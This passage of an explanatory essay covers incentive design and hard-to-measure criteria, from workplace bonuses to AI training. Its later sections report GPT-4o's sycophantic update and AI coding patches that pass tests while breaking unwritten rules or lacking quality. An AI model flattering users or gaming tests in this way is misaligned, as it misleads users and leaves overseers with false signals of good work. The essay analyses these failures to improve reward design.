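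In Shi and Knox's method, the designer lists every objective of the task, asks why each one matters, and asks the same of each answer until only ends in themselves remain. For a self-driving car, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both lead to "minimize time". The designer then chooses a measure for each end, such as the length of the trip in seconds. To weight these measures, the designer chooses between pairs of invented trips, perhaps a fast, expensive one and a slow, cheap one, and each choice rules out some of the possible weights.

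Asking why helps designers replace means with ends, but it doesn't reliably uncover missing criteria. In Shi and Knox's example, "take fuel efficient routes" leads to "minimize cost", while another designer might have answered that such routes reduce pollution. Comparing invented trips cannot fix the omission later, because those trips include only the variables already chosen, so a designer who forgot pollution will never see two trips that differ in it. With recordings of real trips, the designer might at least prefer one that the reward ranks lower, and wonder why. Shi and Knox prove that their calculations work, but they report no test with actual designers.

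### A procedure for listing criteria

The steps below combine this research with an exercise often called a premortem, which Bond and colleagues did not test. Their experiments support making a second attempt and, less strongly, using categories. Their Seagate case supports pooling several people's lists.

1. List alone. Write down every criterion you can before looking at a draft or anyone else's list. Then assume that you have missed half, and try to double the number.
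2. Ask why each item matters, and add any new criterion that the answer reveals.
3. Go through categories, such as short-term and long-term results and each group of people the work affects.
4. Ask the people affected, including those who do the work. Have them write their own lists before they see yours or talk to each other, because discussion tends to pull people towards the ideas they hear.
5. Imagine that a year has passed, everyone has met the target and you regret setting it. Write down what went wrong.
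6. Compare the list with the specification, and mark every criterion that affects the reward. The rest are omitted.

The hotel manager might get these results:

| Step | What she finds | New | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List alone | Rooms cleaned per shift, rooms ready by check-in, clean bathrooms, fresh linen, enough soap and towels; on the second attempt, guests' belongings left alone, broken fittings reported, no wasted cleaning products | 8 | 8 |
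| Ask why | Disinfected door handles and remote controls (from asking why clean bathrooms matter), guests who want to return | 2 | 10 |
| Categories | Housekeepers' injuries, wear on furniture, time to train new staff | 3 | 13 |
| People affected | A fair split of check-out rooms, help with heavy lifting, quiet for sleeping guests, accurate reports of which rooms are ready | 4 | 17 |
| Target met, result bad | Locked doors while the trolley is in the corridor, a check on any guest who hasn't answered the door for days | 2 | 19 |
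| Compare | Only rooms cleaned per shift affects the bonus | 0 | 19 |

She tried to double her first five criteria but found only three more, about what one would expect from the experiments. More than half of the criteria in the table came after the first step, which is why she shouldn't stop there.

She now has to decide what to do about each of the other 18 criteria. Some, such as leaving soap, take so little time that she doesn't need to do anything about them. She should start with criteria that a hurried housekeeper would skip and where skipping them can do serious harm, such as checking on a guest who hasn't answered the door.

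It is best to ask staff before the bonus begins. The support agents at the internet provider knew about the billing fault, but once the bonus began, they were earning money from it.

### Whether more variables are enough

A common reply to Goodhart's law is that designers should specify more variables. If a car dealer pays staff for each car sold and they start selling at a loss, the dealer should have included profit, and would have realized this after a few minutes of imagining what could go wrong. Research on recall supports much of this argument. People leave out much of what they already know and care about, and they can recover some of it with very little effort if they are warned and try again.

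The opposing view is that no list can be complete. A word like "good" covers more variables than anyone can write down, and some of them matter only in unusual combinations, so nobody has had a reason to notice them. The bathroom spray is an example. A new formula can also create new omissions by changing what people do. For example, staff who earn a share of the profit on each car might start pressing customers to take overpriced loans.

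Adding everything to the specification creates new problems. Yang and colleagues found that models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for a smaller model, Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, but many failed without any obvious conflict. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle longer lists better. The researchers also wrote a program that chose which requirements to state. It dropped about half of them, and Llama's average accuracy over the full set rose by 3.8%. Developers don't seem to choose well, since the models met 65.2% of the requirements from existing prompts even when the prompt left them out. In a reward function, every extra term also needs a weight, and Cross and colleagues showed that a reward can include every criterion and still fail because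 the weights are wrong.

The list of criteria should therefore be much longer than the specification. Bond and colleagues give the example of a decision with 30 objectives, only five of which enter the formal comparison of options. Yang and colleagues advise developers to test every known requirement, stated or not, whenever the model or prompt changes. Similarly, the hotel manager could add one or two criteria to the bonus and monitor the others with held-out measures such as spot checks.

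No list of criteria would have included the spray. But a manager who decides not to write a list for that reason will also miss the back injuries, which she could have remembered in an afternoon. If she finds out about the spray at all, it will probably be from the repair bill for the taps, and she can revise the formula then.

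## Hard-to-measure criteria in pay and targets at work

The hotel manager's list has 18 criteria that her bonus ignores, but it doesn't include ways to measure them. She can count towels, but at the end of a shift she has nothing to count that shows whether guests had quiet to sleep. A criterion can be hard to measure for several reasons, and in each case something easier to record is usually available.

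| Why it is hard to measure | Example | Cheap stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| The result appears late | How long a repaired machine keeps running | Repairs finished this week |
| Several people share it | A sale that three colleagues won together | Orders with one person's signature |
| Luck moves it | A salesperson's effect on customer loyalty | Customers visited |
| It takes judgement | Whether pupils can reason about an unfamiliar problem | Scores on a multiple-choice test |
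| Nobody can prove it to an outsider | A builder's courtesy and good advice | Completion by the agreed date |

It helps to know whether a measure is noisy or misses part of the goal. Averaging a year of results removes much of the luck from a noisy measure, but a year of multiple-choice scores is hardly a better guide to students' reasoning than a month of them.

Delayed results are a particular problem with the care of equipment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) point out in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that most accounting systems depreciate machines on a fixed schedule. The accounts therefore look the same whether workers maintain a machine or run it until it breaks, and a factory that pays by the piece may not notice the damage for some time.

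Shared results get harder to reward as the group grows. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, found that when an employer sees only a team's combined output, small teams can have more efficient incentive contracts than large ones. One reason is that each person's share shrinks. If a team splits 20% of its profit equally, someone whose extra work adds $100 to that profit receives $5 in a team of four and 50 cents in a team of 40.

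Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write that people may leave a fact out of a contract if it is visible but hard to prove, to avoid expensive evidence and court errors. A homeowner can easily show a judge when a builder finished the work, but would struggle to prove that the builder gave bad advice.

### How a bonus moves effort between tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom begin with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills the tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Either can happen in their multitask model, depending on how much work on one task draws the teacher's effort away from the others.

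In the model, an agent chooses how much effort to put into each task. The efforts t = (t₁, …, tₙ) cost the agent C(t) and bring the principal a benefit B(t). The principal sees only measurements, which in the simplest version equal effort plus a random error. The wage is a fixed sum plus each measurement multiplied by its bonus rate α.

Random errors in measurement make pay unpredictable, and a worker who dislikes risk needs compensation for bearing it. With one measure, the cost of this risk is ½rα²σ², where r is the worker's dislike of risk, α is the bonus rate and σ² is the variance of the error. The best bonus rates maximise the benefit minus the costs of effort and risk. The fixed sum affects only how the two sides divide what is left.

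Suppose a worker at the support desk divides her effort between closing calls (e₁) and solving problems (e₂). On a flat wage she puts 4 units into each, because, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume, people do some work without a bonus. The company can count only closed calls, so it pays her b for each unit of e₁. She then chooses the efforts that maximise

b·e₁ − ½(e₁ − 4)² − ½(e₂ − 4)² − g(e₁ − 4)(e₂ − 4).

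The squared terms are the cost of moving away from the efforts she would choose on a flat wage. The number g describes how the tasks interact. If g is positive, extra effort on calls makes effort on problems more tiring. Setting the derivatives to zero gives e₁ = 4 + b/(1 − g²) and e₂ = 4 − gb/(1 − g²). Her work is worth 10√(e₁e₂) to the company before wages, or 40 at the start.

| How the tasks interact | Bonus b | Calls closed (e₁) | Problems solved (e₂) | Value before wages |
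|---|---|---|---|---|
| They compete (g = 0.8) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| They compete (g = 0.8) | 0.18 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 40.2 |
| They compete (g = 0.8) | 0.36 | 5 | 3.2 | 40 |
| They compete (g = 0.8) | 1.08 | 7 | 1.6 | 33.5 |
| They are independent (g = 0) | 1.08 | 5.08 | 4 | 45.1 |
| They help each other (g = −0.5) | 1.08 | 5.44 | 4.72 | 50.7 |

A bonus of 1.08 lowers value by 6.5 when the tasks compete and raises it by 5.1 when they are independent. When they compete, even the best bonus, about 0.18, gains the company almost nothing. If the worker's extra effort counts as a loss, the best bonus is about 0.15 when the tasks compete and about 3.6 when they are independent.

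A manager who tried a bonus of 0.36 would see effort on calls rise by a quarter and value stay the same. As with the recommendation feed, she could not detect the problem from these early figures. She could detect it from a held-out measure of solved problems, because effort on solving them would already have fallen by a fifth. The ratio of that loss to the gain in effort on calls is g, which equals 0.8. In practice, she would see results rather than effort, so she could estimate g only roughly, but even knowing the direction of the change would be useful.

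Holmstrom and Milgrom give a general formula for the best bonus on a measured task when a second task is impossible to measure:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task makes effort on the other harder (g at the support desk), while C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task itself becomes tiring. The top line is the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The bottom line reduces the bonus when the measure is noisy or the worker dislikes risk. For example, if the tasks are independent, a unit of effort is worth $10 and rσ₁²C₁₁ equals 1, the best bonus is $5.

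The top line can be zero or negative even if the measure contains no error. Before paying for an exact count, a designer therefore still needs to ask what doing so would displace.

The effect is most extreme when the worker cares only about her total effort, not how she divides it (g = 1 at the support desk). Any bonus for closed calls, however small, would then move all her effort to calls, and value would fall to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this with a home builder. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job without those is worthless to the owner. If the contract rewards punctuality, the builder works only on finishing on time. Under a fixed wage, the builder still does a reasonable amount of work and doesn't mind how it is divided, so the owner can ask for punctuality, courtesy and attention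 to detail. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why contracts for home remodelling seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often include such rewards, and commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality. But they accept that another explanation is plausible, because homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would cancel the deadline anyway.

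### When the count rises in the wrong places

A bonus can also misdirect effort within a single task. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that pay based on something other than the employer's objective generally falls short of the ideal, even when the worker doesn't mind risk. How far it falls short depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

For example, a technician might have two equally common kinds of day, which she can tell apart but her manager can't. On a simple day, each unit of effort closes three calls and earns the company $1. On a hard day, each unit closes one call and earns $3. Putting in e units costs her e²/2 dollars, so ideally she would put in 1 unit on simple days and 3 on hard ones.

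If the manager pays b dollars per closed call, the worker puts in 3b units of effort on simple days and b on hard days. The best bonus is 60 cents per call, at which she puts in 1.8 units on simple days and 0.6 on hard ones. Value minus the cost of effort then averages $0.90 a day, compared with $2.50 under the ideal efforts. The count of closed calls is exact, and a unit of effort adds an average of two calls and $2 of value across both kinds of day. The loss arises because extra effort adds the most calls on the days when it adds the least value.

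Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that this is mathematically the same as dividing effort between tasks, since the technician chooses how much effort to make in each situation. A designer therefore needs more than a count that tracks value well on average. They should also ask where a worker could raise the count most easily, and whether more work there is worth having.

### Evidence from workplaces

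Strong incentives tied to a simple count sometimes work very well. The best-known example is Safelite, which was the largest installer of car windows in the United States. *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)*, by Hall, Lazear and Madigan, quotes Safelite's chief executive, John Barlow. A windscreen took an hour to fit, and he asked what installers were doing for the rest of their eight paid hours if they spent only two and a half fitting them.

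During 1994 and 1995, Safelite moved its installers from an hourly wage to piece rates averaging $20 per window, with a guarantee of about $11 an hour. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, compared output under the two systems using monthly records for about 3,700 installers. After adjusting for month and year, he found output per installer was 36% higher under piece rates. The same installer fitted about 20% more windows than before. Much of the remaining gain came because piece rates helped Safelite keep and hire its most productive installers.

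Lazear estimated that the gain grew from 29% at the time of the switch to 55% after a year, rather than fading as the novelty wore off. Daily pay for a given installer rose by about 10%, while the average labour cost per window fell from $44 to $35. The journal version of the study, Lazear (2000), put the total gain in output at 44% and reported that profits also rose. Much of the difference between 36% and 44% may come from how the percentages were calculated. The 36% figure is a difference of 0.36 in logarithms read directly as a percentage, and the exact conversion is about 43%.

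Safelite could pay for speed because bad work was easy to detect and trace. Most badly fitted windscreens soon broke, and the company knew who had fitted them. The installer had to replace the windscreen without pay and buy the new glass before taking any more paid jobs. Under another arrangement, the company gave the unpaid repair to a random installer in the same shop, who then had a reason to complain to the colleague responsible. Measurement was also cheap, since Safelite had built its computer system partly to manage its stock.

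The switch was not a randomised experiment, and new managers were changing other things at the company too. Comparing people on the two pay systems in the same month controls for changes that affected everyone, but not for changes made in particular places at the same time as the new pay. Lazear still expects some firms to keep hourly wages because they save on monitoring and perhaps get better work.

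*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment in Chinese factories that offered workers a piece-rate bonus for quantity. Workers produced more, but quality fell, as the multitask model predicts. The data covered 126 workers and more than 2,200 observations. The effects were much stronger among workers whose base pay was a flat wage than among those whose base pay was already a piece rate. One likely reason is that the piece-rate workers were already trading quality for quantity before the bonus.

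In Kenya, rewarding teachers for exam results produced narrow gains without obvious harm. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, studied 100 primary schools. In 1998 and 1999, a Dutch aid organisation ran a prize scheme for teachers in 50 of them, chosen at random. The prizes, such as suits and tea sets, were worth 21% to 43% of a typical monthly salary and depended on the whole school's average in district exams. A pupil who missed an exam received a very low score, so teachers could not raise the average by keeping weak pupils away.

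| Outcome in the second year | Difference from the other 50 schools |
|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | +0.22 standard deviations |
| Pupils taking the district exam | +7.0 percentage points |
| District exam scores | +0.14 standard deviations |
| Scores on a separate exam with no prizes | −0.02 standard deviations |
| Test preparation sessions offered | +7.4 percentage points |
| Teacher attendance | +0.2 percentage points |
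| Pupils dropping out | −0.8 percentage points |

A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The differences in results on the separate exam, teacher attendance and dropout rates could easily be due to chance.

About two-thirds of the gain on the prize formula came from getting more enrolled pupils to take the exams. Some of the rest probably came from exam technique. Pupils in the prize schools did better on multiple-choice questions relative to fill-in-the-blank questions, which suggests they had learned to guess when they didn't know the answer. The gain on the formula disappeared once the prizes stopped.

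These results also don't fully fit the critics' prediction. Glewwe and colleagues found no sign that broader learning suffered, as it should have if exam preparation had competed strongly with ordinary teaching. Kenyan teachers often hold preparation sessions in the evenings, at weekends or in the holidays, so the extra sessions may not have displaced lessons. The estimates are imprecise, however, so broader learning could have improved moderately, and even the gap between the effects on the two exams could be due to chance.

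A scheme in India had different results from the one in Kenya. Glewwe and colleagues describe a randomised trial there, by Muralidharan and Sundararaman, in which pupils also improved on unfamiliar kinds of question and in subjects that didn't count towards teachers' rewards. One possible explanation is that strong rewards for individual teachers encouraged real teaching, while the weaker school-wide prizes in Kenya encouraged easy ways to raise the score. In Kentucky, by contrast, Koretz estimated gains of 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined teachers' rewards, but much smaller gains on another test. A designer can't tell from the size of the gain on the rewarded measure whether pupils have improved more broadly.

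The Indian and Safelite results are good reasons not to assume that every hard-to-measure criterion will suffer. The Chinese experiment is the closest test of the model's prediction, because the researchers changed the reward for quantity and measured quality separately. Together, these studies suggest that a designer should check for the trade-off in their own workplace before deciding how much to pay for quantity.

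### Counting programmers' activity

Software companies can count lines of code or commits (sets of changes a programmer saves to a project), but they want useful software, which appears later and usually depends on many people. AI coding tools have made it much easier to raise these counts.

*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. A company that had paid programmers by activity at the old rates could have paid far more for a modest increase in finished software.

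*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor with similar projects that did not. Adopting projects sped up sharply but temporarily, while their code showed lasting increases in complexity and in warnings from automatic checks. He, Miller and colleagues found that these increases contributed to the later slowdown, so a company that judged the tool by its first few weeks of activity would have missed much of the harm.

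Both studies show that a proxy can get worse even if nobody is trying to game it, because a new tool makes the counted thing easier to produce. Neither study tested a bonus, so they don't show how programmers respond to pay. Releases are a better measure than commits, but a team that received a bonus for releases could split one useful release into five. Downloads depend partly on marketing and on how many people need that kind of software. A manager could still track releases and downloads without setting targets for them, and reconsider any activity target when the activity counts start to grow much faster than releases and downloads.

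### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | Works best when | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker bonus | Measured and unmeasured work compete | Less measured output, and less to attract the most productive workers |
| A manager's judgement | Someone close to the work can see quality but not prove it | Favouritism and broken promises |
| Random quality checks | A close look soon reveals bad work | Time spent checking, and bad luck in small samples |
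| Splitting the job | Different people can do the measured and unmeasured tasks | Handovers, and disputes over who takes the hard cases |
| Later payment | Time reveals the result, and the employer can trace it to someone | Workers wait, bear more risk and may leave first |

A weaker bonus is the simplest of these, and employers rely on it heavily. Prendergast (1999) explains that theory predicts little explicit performance pay in jobs where people have many opportunities to shift their effort, as they do in most complex jobs. In the multitask model, the right bonus for a well-measured task depends on how badly the employer measures the tasks that compete with it. But weakening a bonus does harm when tasks do not seriously compete for effort. A company like Safelite would have given up a large gain in output to protect quality that its repair rule already protected.

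An employer can also protect unmeasured work by restricting activities that compete with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a ban on personal phone calls, which is easier to enforce than a rule limiting calls to 2% of the working day. In their model, employers impose more of these restrictions when performance is hard to measure and reward, and they see this as one reason bureaucracies have rigid rules. Such rules can be wasteful. In one of their examples, the employer does best by banning the more valuable of two private activities, because people would spend too much time on it.

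#### Judgement and trust

A manager who works near an employee can often judge parts of the work that objective measures leave out. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, explain that employers use subjective appraisal to reduce the distortions caused by imperfect objective measures. Employees can't prove in court that their work was good, so they have to be able to trust the employer to reward it.

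Suppose the internet provider promises $200,000 in bonuses for problems that supervisors judge to be solved. Once the staff have done the work, it could claim that nobody deserves a bonus. If breaking the promise would cost it $60,000 of profit every year from then on, and it discounts future profit at 20% a year, the loss is worth $300,000 today, so it does better to pay the bonuses. Now suppose a new automatic measure would let it recover half of that annual profit even if nobody trusted the provider. Breaking the promise would then cost only $150,000, which is less than the bonuses, so staff would have good reason to doubt the promise.

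Baker and colleagues show that, for this reason, good enough objective measures can make appraisal bonuses impossible. They also find that in some circumstances better objective measures have the opposite effect, because they make the continuing relationship more valuable and so give the employer more to lose. A company that improves its call data should therefore check whether staff still trust the discretionary part of their pay.

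Judgement also needs some evidence. In the Kenyan study, 75% of the teachers interviewed claimed to have set more homework because of the prizes, but pupils' reports showed no difference between the two groups of schools. A head teacher who relied on teachers' own accounts would have rewarded extra homework that was never set. Asking pupils was a better check and still fairly cheap.

Manzoni (2008), in *On the folly of hoping for A*, criticises research that treats pay and measurement as sufficient to influence people's work and neglects the other means that managers have. He suggests that an intense focus on incentives may be self-fulfilling. If so, a company that assumes its staff will do only what it pays for may eventually make this true.

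#### Checks and penalties

If the employer can measure the second criterion even occasionally, it can pay for that too. At the support desk, a bonus of 1.08 on each task would raise both efforts to 4.6 and value to 46, although the tasks still compete. The company could get close to this by phoning a random sample of customers a week after their calls and rewarding the worker for problems that stayed solved. Few callers replied to its earlier text message, so it would have to pay someone to keep trying the customers who didn't answer.

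Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers who use piece rates often also monitor quality carefully. Penalties can help maintain quality, as they did at Safelite, but they work best when one person is clearly at fault. A support worker who has to take repeat calls unpaid might be penalized for a fault in the billing system.

People may meet a criterion added to the pay formula in a way the designer did not intend. *Incentives for Lawyers* (2017) notes that when a job has several parts, the formula must mirror the firm's profit function precisely. The Kenyan scheme penalised schools for absent pupils partly to reduce dropping out, but teachers could satisfy the formula more easily by getting enrolled pupils to sit the exam, and the dropout rate hardly changed. A separate term for pupils still enrolled at the end of the year would have matched that aim more closely.

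#### Dividing the work

Holmstrom and Milgrom also asked how an employer should divide many small tasks between two identical workers. They found that the workers should never share responsibility for a task, because both would then bear the risk of the same noisy measurement. If one is to work harder than the other, that worker should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, along with strong bonuses, and the other should get the tasks that are hardest to measure. The first worker can then concentrate on the bonus without neglecting hard-to-measure work.

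At the support desk, one group could reset passwords and earn a bonus for each reset, while a second group worked on faults for a salary. Somebody would have to decide which calls were simple, and the first group would gain by handing the second any call that looked slow. Dividing the work also fails when speed and care are parts of the same action, as in fitting a windscreen, because a company can't assign them to different installers.

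#### Waiting for the result

Delaying payment lets an employer account for results that take time to appear. An employer could hold back part of a technician's bonus until the customer's connection had worked for six months. This discourages hasty repairs, but the technician also bears the risk of storms and faulty equipment, so the employer may have to pay more in total.

Ownership goes further, since an owner keeps the long-term gains and losses. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare restaurants owned by chains such as McDonald's and Burger King with those run by franchisees. Franchisees paid the chain at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of the chains' own restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Their explanation is that a franchisee who neglects the restaurant loses part of its future value, so the chain can safely give franchisees strong incentives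 for sales. An employed manager with the same incentives might let the restaurant decline. In the model, ownership works best when the person can tolerate risk and the value of the business doesn't fluctuate much for reasons unrelated to their work.

Later rewards also do little to motivate people who expect to leave. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that a permanent prize scheme might have led teachers to invest more in long-term learning, but note that Kenyan teachers often move between schools. Under a school-wide prize, a teacher who plans to move next year has little to gain from what today's pupils will know in five years.

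## Hard-to-measure criteria in the training of AI systems

No formula can score how helpful or well written an answer is, so developers of language models who want these qualities collect many quick human judgements and train a second model to imitate them. Where a computer can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code, developers often reward whatever passes the check.

### From human ratings to a reward

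Researchers call the first method reinforcement learning from human feedback. It has three steps.

1. People compare answers. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues explain that early work preferred comparisons because scores for single answers were less robust.
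2. A reward model learns to predict the raters' choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). Equal numbers mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the choices.
3. The language model trains on the reward model's score. It writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A penalty usually stops it from moving too far from the original model.

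Some methods skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly. Either way, the reward contains only what affected the raters' choices.

| What the rater can't do | Example | What may decide the choice instead |
|---|---|---|
| See it | Whether the model really ran the calculation it describes | A convincing description |
| Check it | Whether a legal reference is correct | A confident tone |
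| Wait for it | Whether advice to confront a boss turns out well | How supportive the advice feels |

Suppose raters compare two answers to a tax question, one correct but hesitant and the other wrong but confident. Raters who look up the rule choose the correct answer, and the rest choose the wrong one 75% of the time. If 20% of raters look up the rule, raters prefer the wrong answer in 60% of comparisons, and a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly scores the wrong answer about 0.4 points higher. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would only make that figure more precise. Raters prefer the correct answer in most comparisons only if more than a third of them look up the rule.

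In practice, reward models tend to overfit to superficial features such as answer length, formatting quirks and raters' biases, according to *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, the company published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

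OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

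A new reward can therefore override a criterion that the old one protected. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the buttons score the flattering one 2 points higher. If the buttons get 10% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.9 to 0.2, but if they get more than a third, the flattering answer wins. OpenAI's account gives no weights, so these numbers are invented.

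OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before launch.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | Not part of the launch process |

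OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

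The user trial was a weak check on the new reward because both relied on much the same evidence. The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If training on user approval produces flattery that users enjoy, a trial that measures user approval will make the flattery look like an improvement. The expert testers were more useful because they were judging something other than user approval.

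OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and give hands-on testing more weight. It committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the user trial looked good. It also planned to let users opt in to early testing and to provide fuller notes on each update.

#### Which cause it shows

The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, so ignorance doesn't explain the omission. However, OpenAI underestimated how important people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had become. Nothing in its account suggests a legal barrier.

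Measurement difficulty explains much of what went wrong with the reward. A button press records how a user felt about an answer at the time, but nobody had a comparable signal for whether the answer helped them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

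The missing launch check is harder to excuse as a measurement problem. OpenAI was already researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of its launch process. It began adding a sycophancy evaluation soon after the rollback, so a rough one was probably feasible earlier. Low priority seems a better explanation, which is closer to lack of care. The evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which had reasons to describe the episode as an honest mistake. To be more certain, an outsider would need to see the earlier proposals for evaluations and the reasons for rejecting them.

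### Tests as a reward for code

For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the rater with an automatic check. An answer earns the reward if it matches the known solution or, for code, passes a set of tests, regardless of how confident it sounds.

A test covers only the behaviour that somebody has written into it. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes proposed code changes, written by AI, that follow the instructions, match the local style and pass every test, but break an unwritten business rule. Other criteria are well known but difficult to test, such as whether the documentation is clear.

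*Research Update* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared tests with human review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests that human programmers had written for those tasks in 38% of attempts. METR's researchers then examined 15 patches, each for a different task, and judged that none could have been merged into the projects' code without more work.

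| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Patches that passed the tests tended to have a working core function, but METR could infer little from a pass about the other criteria, although four patches are too few to be sure. METR estimated that those four needed an average of 26 minutes of further work, on tasks that had taken their human authors an average of 1.3 hours.

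A larger study, METR (2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to score fixes for real software problems. Four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, along with 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They did not know whether a human or an AI had written each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 68% to allow for this strictness. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Average scores were 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers than under the tests.

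The maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to solve the problem. The Decoder noted that many rejections were for functional errors rather than style. The tests therefore not only ignored quality but also measured inaccurately whether the code worked.

The gap looks even larger when measured as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 50 minutes when the tests judged success and 8 minutes when the maintainers did. These estimates are rough because the benchmark had few tasks short or long enough to make them precise.

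The models had one attempt and no feedback, unlike most human contributors, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. Neither study looked at training, so they show what a reward based on these tests would miss, but not whether such a reward caused the poor code. Quality also improved in some later models, and the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, which the tests don't measure. There may be little trade-off between making code work and making it readable, or Anthropic may have rewarded quality in some other way.

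#### Newer results

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, asked more than 20 maintainers to define acceptable code for 150 tasks. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task. Their criteria include tests, limits on which files a patch may change, and a language model's judgement of the patch's style. A patch that fails any criterion marked as a "blocker" scores zero.

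In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. It used the function only for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the remaining lines would still go to the old place. The maintainer had made this problem a blocker.

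Opus 4.8 had the best scores in June 2026, with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. These are average scores, not the share of patches a maintainer would accept. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to a second version.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a case where such a problem appeared later. An agent changed a program that reads schedules, and its change passed the current tests. A later task required the program to accept "sun" as the end of a range of weekdays. The agent succeeded when it started from the human developers' version of the code, but when it started from its own earlier version, 8 of 10 tests failed because of an error in code unrelated to the new task.

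Having agents write more tests is not enough to close these gaps. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' fixes for performance problems such as slow code. More than a third of the fixes changed some tests, but only one in nine included a test of performance. Some of the new tests also passed on the unfixed code. FrontierCode checks for this fault by running the agent's tests on the old code and requiring them to fail.

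OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may also fail a different but equally valid solution. A reward based on such tests would teach a model to copy incidental details of the original solution.

### Checklists as rewards

A rubric is a checklist of yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight. A grader, usually another language model, decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is

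r = Σwⱼcⱼ / Σwⱼ,

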